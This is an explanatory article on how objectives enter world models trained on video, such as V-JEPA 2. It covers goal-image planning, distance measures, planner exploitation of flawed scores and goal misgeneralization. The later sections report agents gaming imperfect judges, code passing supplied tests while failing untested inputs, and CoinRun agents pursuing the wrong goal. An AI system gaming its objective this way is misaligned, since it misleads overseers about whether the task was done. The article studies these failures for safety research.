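# Where human preferences and norms enter AI systems trained mainly on video

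## What does a system learn from watching video, and what does it not learn?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will develop, often given an action. Engineers want world models mainly for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, because a machine that can predict the results of several actions can compare them before it moves. To act on its predictions, the machine also needs an objective and a planner. The objective scores outcomes, and is called a cost when lower scores are better and a reward when higher scores are better. The planner searches for the actions whose predicted results score best.

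Video is attractive as training material because there is so much of it. Most of it is passive, meaning it was recorded without the learner acting, and it usually has no labels for actions or success. A network can learn a lot from it about how objects and people move, but this training does not teach it which outcomes are worth bringing about, so an objective has to come from somewhere else.

### Learning by filling in gaps

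Training a network to predict video needs no labels because the video already contains the correct answers. Software hides part of a clip, the network predicts the hidden part from the rest, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) to reduce the error. Over millions of clips, the error falls only if the network learns regularities, such as that a ball rolling behind a sofa tends to come out at the other end.

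Designs differ in what counts as an error during training. A pixel predictor reconstructs the missing patches as an image, so every wrong pixel adds to its error, including pixels that nobody could have predicted. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. Its network instead predicts representations, which are the lists of numbers into which a network turns images or clips. The encoder, which produces those numbers, trains together with the predictor, so the two can learn representations that keep the path of a moving object and leave out the grass. The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed this design in 2022 under the name joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

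V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, applies it to video. Take a full clip $y$ and a copy $x$ with patches missing. Training minimises

$$\|P(\Delta_y, E(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(\bar{E}(y))\|_1$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor and $\Delta_y$ marks the positions of the missing patches. The double bars add up the absolute differences between predicted and target numbers, at the missing patches only. The targets come from $\bar{E}$, a second copy of the encoder whose weights follow those of $E$ as a slow-moving average, and "sg" (stop-gradient) keeps training from adjusting that copy directly. All this machinery guards against a cheap solution that Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, their paper on the successor model, spell out: if the encoder turned every clip into the same constant vector, the predictor would always be right and the representation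 would be useless.

An objective that scores representations can respond only to information the encoder kept, and V-JEPA 2 kept rather little about exactly where things are, at least in a form that is easy to read out. When Mur-Labadia and colleagues fitted a linear readout of depth to its features, the error on an indoor benchmark was 0.682. The error was 0.307 for V-JEPA 2.1, a larger model whose training also scores the visible patches. An objective meant to keep a gripper well away from a child's hand would need this kind of spatial detail.

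### From spectator to action-conditioned model

Meta's team first trained V-JEPA 2 on 22 million samples, more than one million hours of video. The resulting model could fill in missing parts of a clip, but it did not account for actions a machine might take. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) see this as a general weakness of learning by observation. They write that such systems struggle to separate correlation from causation, and that what they learn is not connected to an ability to act.

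In the second stage, the team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on under 62 hours of video from Droid, a public dataset in which people steer a tabletop robot arm by remote control. Each training clip lasts four seconds, at four frames a second. Each frame comes with seven recorded numbers, three for the position of the arm's end, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. An action is the change in these numbers from one frame to the next. The predictor learns to predict the representation of the next frame from the frames, arm positions and actions so far. It is called an action-conditioned model because it takes a proposed action as input and predicts the result.

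The team left out every record of what the human operators were trying to do. Training used no rewards, task names or success labels, and the roughly 23,000 recordings included failures. A failed grasp is as useful for this training as a successful one, because both show what happens when the gripper closes at a certain spot. When the researchers later wanted the robot to carry out tasks, they specified the goal with photographs of the desired result.

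*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) notes that JEPA pipelines typically train representations and action-conditioned dynamics first, and only then add a control policy or a solver. LeWAM instead trains one model to predict the next state and to generate actions, so whoever produced the recorded actions influences the system's behaviour from the start.

### How much physics does it pick up?

The best-known evidence comes from adapting a method used in research on infants. Psychologists show a baby two nearly identical scenes, one of them physically impossible, and time how long the baby looks at each. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied this method to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. The model predicts the representation of upcoming frames, and the experimenters measure how far the prediction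 is from the representation of the actual frames, a distance they call surprise. In one kind of pair, a ball rolls behind a screen in both videos but never reappears in one of them. The video with the larger surprise counts as the model's choice of the impossible one, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, a pixel predictor, and two language models that accept video did barely better than untrained networks. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of distinct video still scored above 70% on IntPhys. V-JEPA was weakest on events between objects. On GRASP, it did not do significantly better than untrained networks on collisions or on solidity (the principle that one object cannot pass through another). These scores are roughly best-case figures, because the researchers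 chose, for each model and each physical property, the length of preceding video that gave the best score.

Scores are lower on harder tests. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses photorealistic scenes with moving cameras and keeps objects out of sight for longer. V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5% on it, and people scored 96.4%. Training on footage closer to what a child sees did not help. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) reports that a V-JEPA trained on 472 hours of video from cameras worn on three children's heads scored at chance (50%) on the same benchmark.

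It is also unclear what the original 98% measured. An object that teleports breaks both the laws of physics and the low-level statistics of motion in ordinary video, and either could raise the prediction error. *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* (Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod, 2026) separated the two by mirroring videos left to right, turning them upside down or running them backwards. A mirrored video is still physically possible, while an upside-down one with falling objects is not. On GRASP, V-JEPA's prediction error tracked whether the videos were physically possible. On IntPhys, the benchmark where the model had scored 98%, the error rose for the mirrored videos but not for the impossible ones.

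The contrast with pixel prediction is also less sharp than it first looked. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) trained small readout networks on the frozen features of several models. VideoMAE, which learns by reconstructing pixels, scored best on IntPhys 2. Its readout ranked every possible clip above every impossible one in 73.9% of scenes, compared with 66.0% for V-JEPA 2, though results varied widely between runs. On a second benchmark, V-JEPA scored highest at 95.0%, compared with 91.9% for VideoMAE. A trained readout can show that the features contain information, but not that the model uses it in its own predictions.

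As of November 2026, models still do worse than people at intuitive physics. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested models on physics problems that require both vision and hearing. The paper's own model averaged 65.5% in one group of tasks, level with Google's Gemini-4 Argon, and the best models trailed people by over 20 points on average. A network that watches video, then, learns real regularities about objects, reliably in simple scenes but unevenly in cluttered ones.

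### Why a perfect predictor would still lack an objective

Even if the gap closed and flawless predictions brought the training loss above to zero, the loss would still contain no term for whether an outcome is good. It treats a clip of someone setting a cup on a shelf and a clip of the cup smashing on the floor the same if the network predicts both. Prediction error can't stand in for disapproval either, because common accidents produce little of it and an unusual act of kindness may produce a lot.

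The standard mathematics of decision-making keeps the two things apart. In the form that Dupoux and colleagues give it, an agent chooses a policy, a rule for picking actions, so as to maximise the expected value of a sum with one term for each time step:

$$r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^{2}\,r(s_2,a_2)+\dots$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The world model is the transition model $M$, which takes the current state and action and gives the probability of each next state. It does not include the reward. Replacing $r$ with $-r$ therefore leaves $M$ and its prediction error on any video unchanged, but reverses the ranking of policies. Prediction error alone cannot show which of the two rewards is right, however much video is used. The same is true of any other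 pair of reward functions over the same states and actions.

For example, suppose someone is reading at a kitchen table with a half-full mug of coffee on it, and a robot's world model predicts the results of three actions. One reward function gives 10 points for a clear table, and another gives 10 points for a drink within the person's reach. Both subtract a point for each second of work.

| Action | Predicted result | "Clear table" reward | "Drink in reach" reward |
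|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the mug to the sink | Table clear, coffee gone, 8 seconds | 2 | −8 |
| Sweep the mug off the table | Table clear, mug broken, 2 seconds | 8 | −2 |
| Leave the mug alone | Table occupied, coffee in reach, 0 seconds | 0 | 10 |

Under the first reward, the planner sweeps the mug onto the floor, and under the second it leaves the mug where it is. The predictions are identical and correct in both cases. Even the second reward is poor, because it ranks smashing the mug above carrying it to the sink. Smashing is quicker, and nobody gave the mug a value.

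Video shows many people pursuing aims, so a model that predicts kitchen scenes well must in some way predict that people wipe up spills. Such a model may hold plenty of information about what people do, and perhaps about what they want. But it holds this information in $M$ as facts about people, and a further step has to turn those facts into a reward. The same facts can serve different aims. For example, a burglar and a carer could both use an accurate forecast of when a family leaves the house.

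### Human choices before any objective

The world model still reflects human choices. People decide what to film and upload, and engineers decide what to keep. Dupoux and colleagues point out that learning by observation requires someone to supply the data and the prediction task, and that both usually take considerable human expertise.

In V-JEPA 2, those decisions extended to how often training drew on each source. Its designers combined four video collections with a set of still images and tuned the sampling rates by hand. Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips of people handling objects, for example throwing or uncovering them, has 168 hours of video and supplied 5.6% of the training samples, while general YouTube video, with about 1.6 million hours, supplied 18.8%. Tutorials supplied the largest share, at 31.8%.

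The team also filtered the YouTube videos, partly to remove noise such as cartoons and clip art. They cut the videos into scenes, computed a list of numbers for each scene, and used clustering to retrieve scenes that matched a target distribution. The target consisted of four existing datasets: Kinetics (human activities), Something-Something v2, COIN (instructional video) and EpicKitchen (cooking). The filter raised average accuracy by 1.4 points on six classification tests, three of which came from the datasets used to define the target. The team thus selected video partly for its resemblance to what earlier researchers had thought worth collecting.

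For V-JEPA 2.1, the designers raised the YouTube share to 72% and cut tutorials to 10%. Such choices affect what a model learns. In experiments by Garrido and colleagues, V-JEPA stayed close to chance on IntPhys when trained only on Something-Something v2, but did clearly better when trained on the 128-hour sample of tutorials, a comparable amount of video.

A filter that favours cooking videos makes a system's predictions better in kitchens than in places people seldom film, but it does not make the system prefer cooking. Any objective that someone adds later will depend on those uneven predictions.

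### Preferences, norms and where an objective can attach

A preference is what a person wants, which their behaviour may or may not reveal. The reader at the table may want the rest of the coffee but not touch it for half an hour. A norm is a shared standard of what people ought to do, and others may criticise or punish those who break it. One such norm is to ask before clearing away a guest's drink. A robot can break this norm without going against the guest's preference. If it takes the coffee without asking, the guest may not mind, but the other people at the table may still think the robot rude.

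Engineers write an objective to put some of what people want into a form that a planner can use. The objective can match people's wishes in every test and still fail afterwards. Suppose all the mugs in the test kitchen were empty, so clearing them pleased everyone. In a home, the same robot finds a half-full mug that someone is still drinking from and carries it to the sink. This is misgeneralization, in which a system acts competently in a new situation but pursues an objective other than the intended one. Dropping the mug would instead be a failure of skill.

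An objective can attach to a world model trained on video in the following places:

- A goal image, a picture of the desired end state that the planner tries to match.
- A fixed cost module, whose built-in costs training never changes; LeCun's proposed version is the intrinsic cost.
- A guardrail, a cost or constraint meant to keep plans safe whatever the task.
- Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain observed behaviour.
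- A progress reward, a learned estimate of how far along a task a video frame is.
- Language, usually through a vision-language model, a network trained on images or video together with text.
- Human judgement of imagined futures, in which people rate or compare outcomes that the model predicts.
- Social norms, which a system might learn from video of how people treat one another.

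## What does a goal picture tell a planning system?

The simplest way to attach an objective to a world model is to photograph the desired result. A person arranges the scene as they want it, photographs it and puts everything back. The robot then has to make the camera's view match the photograph. Nobody has to write a reward function or label any video. The encoder already turns images into representations, so an engineer only has to choose how to measure the distance between two of them. According to *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026), engineers have written that measure by hand, after training, in every joint-embedding world model deployed so far.

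### From a photograph to a movement

Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC plans this way. For each movement of the arm, the system that Assran and colleagues built goes through these steps:

1. The encoder turns the current camera frame and the goal image into representations. Each is a grid of 16 by 16 patches with 1,408 numbers per patch, about 360,000 numbers in all.
2. The planner draws 800 candidate actions at random from a bell curve centred on no movement.
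3. For each candidate, the predictor computes the representation of the frame that should follow.
4. The planner scores the candidate by the distance between that prediction and the goal's representation.
5. The planner keeps the ten best candidates, fits the bell curve to them and draws again. After ten rounds it settles on the curve's mean.
6. The arm makes that one movement, the camera takes a new frame, and the cycle starts over.

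Engineers call this search by repeated sampling the cross-entropy method. It needs nothing from the objective except a score for each candidate. The score here is

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat a_{1:T}) = \|P(\hat a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g\|_1$$

where $z_k$ and $z_g$ are the representations of the current frame and the goal image, $s_k$ is the arm's current position, $\hat a_{1:T}$ is a candidate sequence of $T$ actions, and $P$ is the predictor, run forward through all of them. The double bars again stand for a sum of absolute differences, known as the L1 distance, but here it covers every patch. In the main experiments $T$ was 1, so the planner looked a single action ahead, and no action could move the gripper more than about 13 cm. The objective has no term for effort, breakage or anything else.

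### The robot trials

The team tested the system on robot arms in two labs that don't appear in the training data, using one ordinary uncalibrated camera. They ran each task ten times in each lab, varying the object's location or the arm's starting pose between trials.

The team compared its system with two others. Octo outputs actions directly, without planning. It had already been trained on over a million robot recordings, and the team trained it further to imitate the human operators in Droid, given a goal image. Cosmos is a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video. The team adapted it to predict the results of actions and ran the same kind of search with it, but only in the second lab.

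| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, lab 2 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding the cup | 15% | 75% | – | – |
| Move while holding the box | 70% | 75% | – | – |
| Pick and place the cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick and place the box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

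A goal image and a distance measure are enough to get useful behaviour from a model trained without rewards. However, the comparison with Cosmos reflects both the quality of each model's predictions and the amount of search each could do in practice. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, even with only 80 candidates per round, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with 800.

The samples are also small. V-JEPA 2-AC grasped the box in 5 of 20 grasping trials but completed 13 of 20 pick-and-place trials with it, even though pick-and-place also requires grasping the box. Either the trials differed in difficulty or twenty attempts are too few to compare tasks.

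### What people supplied besides the final picture

For pick-and-place, the researchers gave the system three pictures: the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The system worked towards the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4, on a fixed schedule. People had thus already split the task into parts, ordered them and decided how long each should take. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that pick-and-place without the intermediate pictures would require planning further ahead, which is hard because prediction errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

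People also chose where to put the camera. The researchers tried several positions by hand before settling on one that worked for all the experiments. The position matters because the model has to infer from the image alone which way is "left" for the arm, often with the arm's base out of view. The researchers later found that the error in the directions it inferred changed almost linearly with the camera's angle around the table.

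Results from elsewhere suggest that a favourable set-up matters a great deal. In *What drives success in physical planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran V-JEPA 2-AC in a simulated kitchen without further training. It succeeded in about 16% of reaching tasks, compared with 100% in Meta's two labs. This is a harsh test because simulated images differ from the real video the model learned from, but a home would differ from the labs too.

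### Choosing an encoder and a distance

An earlier system shows how much the choice of representation matters. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trained a predictor on top of a frozen copy of DINOv2, a network trained on still images. Its planner also used the cross-entropy method, but minimized the squared distance between predicted and goal representations. On 50 random start-goal pairs per task, it succeeded in 98% of simulated maze trials, 96% of trials with a wall to get around, 92% of arm-reaching trials and 90% of trials of Push-T, in which the system pushes a T-shaped block into position.

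When DINO-WM used one vector for the whole image instead of one per patch, its score on Push-T, a block-pushing task, fell from 90% to 44%, while its maze score barely changed. A single vector apparently loses spatial detail that is needed for pushing blocks but not for the maze. DINO-WM also did much worse with unfamiliar objects, succeeding in 34% of trials when Zhou and colleagues tested it on block shapes it had not trained on.

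Terver and colleagues then varied the components one at a time. Squared distance (L2) worked better than L1 in every planning set-up they tried, and DINO encoders worked better than V-JEPA encoders, which they attributed to DINO's sharper separation of objects. Their best combination outperformed V-JEPA 2-AC at reaching in the simulated kitchen (25% against 16%) but not at placing objects (31% against 33%). They also found that a model could accurately predict the results of long action sequences and still fail at the task.

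### A shadow and a cup

Accurate prediction may not be enough, partly because the distance counts every difference between two images, including ones nobody cares about. This problem was obvious in older planners that compared raw pixels, because a large object such as the robot's own arm dominated the score. Comparing representations instead of pixels reduces the problem but does not remove it.

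This example uses invented numbers on V-JEPA 2-AC's grid of 256 patches. The goal image shows a cup on its mark on an evenly lit table. One candidate plan puts the cup on the mark but leaves the arm where it casts a faint shadow over 150 patches. Another keeps the arm out of the light but leaves the cup in the wrong place, which affects 8 patches, 4 where the cup is and 4 where it should be.

| | Cup right, faint shadow | Cup wrong, no shadow |
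|---|---|---|
| Patches that differ from the goal | 150 | 8 |
| Difference in each number | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| L1 distance | 150 × 1,408 × 0.02 = 4,224 | 8 × 1,408 × 0.3 ≈ 3,379 |
| Squared distance | 150 × 1,408 × 0.02² ≈ 84 | 8 × 1,408 × 0.3² ≈ 1,014 |

Under L1, the planner leaves the cup in the wrong place. L2 gets this case right because squaring makes a few large differences count for more than many small ones, which may be part of why L2 did better in the experiments. But squaring only changes the weighting, and if the shadow changed each number by 0.07, the misplaced cup would have the smaller distance under L2 too.

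Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, give a general account of the problem. They split the squared distance into contributions from separate directions in the space of representations:

$$\|z-z_g\|_2^2=\sum_j (c_j-c_{g,j})^2$$

where $c_j$ and $c_{g,j}$ are the coordinates of the two representations along direction $j$. For two images picked at random, direction $j$ contributes $2\lambda_j$ on average, where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the representations along it. They call this contribution metric leverage. If an encoder stores the cup's position in a direction with little variance, a simple readout can recover the position exactly, and yet the position hardly affects the distance.

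Hu and colleagues found roughly this in LeWorldModel (LeWM), a small world model from 2026 that learns its encoder and predictor together. On a task with a single cube, readouts recovered most of the relevant variables, but the rank correlation between representation distance and real distance was 0.00, compared with 0.46 for DINO-WM. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put everything in the same order.) They then added a training term that makes the two distances agree more closely, which raised LeWM's success rates by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points across five tasks with one of their planners.

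The repair requires someone to list the variables that matter, such as a block's position and angle, so a person's judgement of what is important enters the encoder's training before anyone takes a goal photograph. The repair also requires an encoder that can still learn those variables. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes encoders that avoid the trivial constant solution but still leave out physical information that planning needs. Changing the distance measure cannot recover that information.

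### When does a smaller distance mean progress?

A goal picture helps a planning system judge how far it has left to go, but mostly when the goal is already close. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests the world model LeWM on TwoRoom, a toy task in which a dot has to pass through a doorway into another room. For every possible position of the dot, the paper compares the distance to the goal in the model's representation with the length of the shortest open path. The rank correlation between the two was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal, but −0.17 over the whole map for the same goal. Some regions far from the goal had deceptively low representation distances, and the dot got stuck in every failed run. Success fell from 91% for goals 25 steps away to 27% for goals 75 steps away.

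Inaccurate predictions did not cause the failures. When You and colleagues replaced the model's predictions with the simulator's true outcomes, success at 75 steps fell from 24% to 19% on the 100 trials used for this check. Quadrupling the number of candidates in the search helped by at most 3.2 points on any task.

They suggest that the representations lie on something like a bent sheet. Neighbouring positions have neighbouring representations, but the sheet curves back on itself, so two points can be close in a straight line and far apart along the sheet. To measure distance along the sheet, they link each training image to its nearest neighbours and find the shortest route through the links. This raised success at 75 steps to 95% without retraining.

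On the same task, Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found that far from the goal, the average representation distance *fell* as the true distance grew, so the planner could score a move away from the goal as an improvement. In 26 of 37 failures, the dot finished farther from the goal than it had started. Singh trained a small network to estimate how many steps separate two frames and had the planner minimize that estimate instead, which raised success on distant goals from 13 of 50 to 49 of 50. At equal straight-line distance, the learned estimate was 24% higher for positions on the other side of the wall, while the original distance was 4% lower.

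The fix did not transfer well to LeWM's released weights, which gave less accurate predictions. With those weights, planning with the learned cost function reached 17 of 50 goals, while planning with a simpler one based on a linear readout of the dot's position reached 35.

TwoRoom is a very simple world, and neither paper shows that a household robot would fail in the same way. But *LiND-JEPA* (2026) reports the same flattening for DINO-WM on this task, so it is not unique to LeWM. In two other navigation tasks, *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) found that the raw distance could favour a spot that looked similar to the goal but lay across a wall. Going through a doorway to get around the wall often makes the view less like the goal at first. If the planner stops looking ahead before the view becomes more like the goal again,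 the right first move scores worse than a useless one.

This probably explains much of why the intermediate pictures helped in the V-JEPA 2-AC trials. A picture of the gripper holding the cup gives the system a next goal that is close enough for distance to be a decent guide.

Hu and colleagues prove a bound that covers both sources of error. Suppose the planner picks the best-scoring of $M$ candidates. Its excess error, meaning how much farther it ends from the goal than the best candidate would have (in squared distance between real states), is at most

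$$2s_q\sqrt{M(1-\rho)}$$

plus a term for prediction errors. Here $\rho$ is the correlation, across the candidates, between representation distance and real distance, and $s_q$ is the spread of the real distances. With perfect correlation and perfect predictions, the planner picks the best candidate. Short of that the guarantee is weak: with 300 candidates and a correlation of 0.9, the first term alone allows an error of about 11 times the spread.

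Physical contact is another problem, because a gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it, but only the second can lift it. You et al. suspect this is why their road-like distance, even with the simulator's true outcomes, solved only 74% of the hardest cube problems and 36% of the hardest Push-T problems. V-JEPA 2-AC's low grasping scores fit the same explanation, though Assran et al. attribute them to imprecise control of the gripper.

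The distance between two states is also the same in both directions, but the difficulty of getting from one to the other often isn't. Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026) point out in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* that this asymmetry arises because some changes are irreversible. For example, a single push can break a mug, but no sequence of pushes can make it whole again.

### What an exact distance would still miss

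If engineers solved all of this, and the score always equalled the true number of steps to the pictured scene, the robot would reach that scene more reliably, but it would still have no information about how it should get there. The formula for V-JEPA 2-AC compares only the last predicted frame with the goal, so carrying a full cup over an open laptop scores the same as carrying it around the laptop, provided nothing spills. Terver and colleagues note that a planner could also score the intermediate frames, but then somebody has to decide which ones are bad.

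The objective also doesn't measure side effects outside the picture, because both representations come from frames taken by one camera. If the arm knocks a plate off the far edge of the table, out of view, the score does not change. If the plate starts in view and the goal image shows a table with only a cup on it, pushing the plate onto the floor even improves the score, because it makes the view more like the goal.

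A photograph also contains a lot that nobody meant to ask for. Someone who wants the cup on the shelf may have taken the picture when the blinds were open and a newspaper was on the table. The 256 patches include those details too. An engineer could set the planner to count only the patches around the shelf, but the person's preference would then enter through both the photograph and the choice of patches.

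Current tests would rarely reveal this. The study by You et al. took each start and goal from the same recorded episode, and it notes that goals outside its data remain untested. In such pairs, nearly every difference between the two images is something the robot is supposed to change. At home, the differences also include whatever people have done since the goal photograph was taken. If someone has unfolded the newspaper and is reading it, a robot that can fold newspapers gets a better score by taking it from them and folding it. This would be misgeneralization, because the person only wanted a cup put away.

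## Why does a planner exploit mistakes in its objective?

A plan can score highest because it is good or because the objective overrates it, and a planner's search cannot distinguish the two. When an overrated plan wins, engineers say that the planner has exploited a mistake in its objective. This takes no cunning, since the planner only has to pick the plan with the highest score. The robot that takes someone's newspaper to match a photograph is one example. Objectives learned from data have the same weakness, because data never determine the correct score for every situation.

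### Where the score can go wrong

For each action, the world model predicts an outcome $\hat o$ and the objective $\hat r$ scores it. People care about $r(o)$, the real value of the real outcome. The gap between the two splits into a prediction error and a scoring error:

$$\hat r(\hat o)-r(o)=\underbrace{[\hat r(\hat o)-\hat r(o)]}_{\text{prediction}}+\underbrace{[\hat r(o)-r(o)]}_{\text{scoring}}$$

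In a prediction error, the model shows a cup rising with the gripper even though the fingers missed it. In a scoring error, the robot does clear the cup away, and the objective gives it the highest score even though someone was still drinking from it.

Unfamiliar situations are a third source of trouble, because both errors tend to grow outside the training data, where nothing has corrected either network. A search easily reaches these situations, since many of the plans it can try are unlike anything in the recordings.

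The two errors need different repairs, so it helps to measure them separately. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) describes a way to do this for Atari games. The world model predicts 60 steps under a fixed series of actions, and a frozen detector identifies the rewards in the predicted frames. The experimenters then replace parts of the predicted record with the real one and measure how much the error in the total reward shrinks. A similar swap let You and colleagues trace the TwoRoom failures to the distance measure.

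### Why more search makes it worse

Suppose a planner compares $n$ plans that are all equally good. Each score carries an independent error drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winner is then simply the plan with the largest error, and on average it looks better than it is by

$$m_n=n\int x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of an error below $x$.

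| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

No single score is biased here. The bias comes from choosing the maximum, and it grows slowly, never exceeding $\sqrt{2\ln n}$.

The calculation assumes that the plans are equally good and that their errors are independent, equally spread and normally distributed. Real plans differ in quality. Suppose their true values are also normally distributed, with standard deviation 1, and are unrelated to the errors. The best-scoring of 1,000 plans then scores about 4.6 above average but is really about 2.3 better, so search is still worth doing even though the score doubles the apparent gain.

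Errors are rarely independent, because similar plans tend to share them. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the overestimate is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times what it would be with independent errors. V-JEPA 2-AC's 800 candidates per round therefore produce a smaller overestimate than 800 independent ones would. However, the cross-entropy method bases each new round on the previous round's top scorers, which moves the search towards any region where errors raise the scores.

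Whether extra search leads to worse plans depends mostly on how errors in the score are distributed. If the errors follow a bell curve, extra search inflates the score but does not make the chosen plan worse on average. Rare, large errors can make it worse. Suppose the model wrongly predicts success for one plan in 1,000, and any such plan outscores every plan the model scores accurately. A search over 10 random plans includes one of these false successes about 1% of the time, and a search over 1,000 includes one about 63% of the time. The larger search also finds better plans among those scored accurately, but it usually picks a false success instead.

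The more closely a planner's scores match real outcomes, the more it gains from search. *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Prophet, a video model built for training robot policies. A fixed policy proposed four short action sequences, Prophet generated a video of each, and a separate network scored the final frames. The rank correlation between these scores and the outcomes in a simulator was 0.06. Prophet's videos showed the arm moving as commanded, but often showed the object ending up where a different action would have put it. If scores and outcomes followed bell curves with that correlation, the best-scoring of four actions would beat a random one by only 0.06 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.03 for perfect scores. The researchers' fix raised the correlation to 0.36.

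Could a model be good enough to rule out exploitation altogether? *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another while reality ranks them the other way round:

$$J_{\text{model}}(\pi)>J_{\text{model}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{real}}(\pi')>J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward. The paper proves that, over the set of all policies, including those that change over time, a model either reproduces the entire real ranking of policies or reverses at least one pair. This excludes the degenerate case where every policy scores the same. The paper also finds that exploitation is essentially unavoidable on other large sets of policies.

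This result is weaker than it sounds, because the reversed pair may be two bad policies that differ only slightly and that no planner would choose. The paper therefore also defines a version that tolerates small reversals, and it derives a planning horizon within which a model is safe in that sense.

### Over-optimization and misgeneralization

Over-optimization means raising a flawed score past the point where it still tracks what people want. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained to assemble a nut with a vision-language model as its judge. The judge sometimes reported success too early, and the agent's score climbed throughout training even though the agent never completed the task. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in video generation. When researchers trained robot world models to score well with general-purpose video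 judges, some of the resulting videos scored highly but violated the task.

The damage can be hard to notice. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) discuss a driving system that learns to predict what human drivers do. Most of its error comes from ordinary roads, where drivers drift harmlessly a little to the left or right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one situation in 10,000 is a hazard. If a new version lowers the error by 0.001 on ordinary roads and raises it by 5 in hazards, its average error still falls, because the hazards add only 0.0005 to the average. Selecting by average error would therefore pick the more dangerous version. The paper also argues that more capable systems can exploit subtler gaps, for example by writing code that passes every supplied test but fails on an untested input.

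In all these cases the system does well on the objective it was given, whereas in misgeneralization it does badly even on that, because it has learned to pursue something else that coincided with the objective in every training case. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) drew this distinction in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and gave what they describe as the first empirical demonstrations of misgeneralization.

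### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco and colleagues' best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which is the only way to earn points. They trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, using reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. In all of these levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

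They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged enemies and crossed obstacles skilfully, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout training, but agents could earn it by learning either to get the coin or to go right, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

The 100,000 levels did not prevent this, because they varied everything except the coin's position. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results, and more randomization helped further.

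Follow-up tests examined the agents' critic, a network that estimates future reward. On 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic gave much higher values near the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The critic and the policy, which chooses the agent's actions, had therefore learned different wrong goals from the same reward.

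The wrong goal can also be a color rather than a direction. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze was later given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. The training data fit "yellow things" and "lines" equally well, so whether this counts as a mistake depends on which goal the designers intended.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replicated the CoinRun result and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level learned to collect coins anywhere. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports success with an agent that kept learning in the altered levels without any reward. Both remedies require someone to have varied the coin's position or to have access to levels where it varies, but in a home, nobody has a list of the things that were constant during training and will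 later change.

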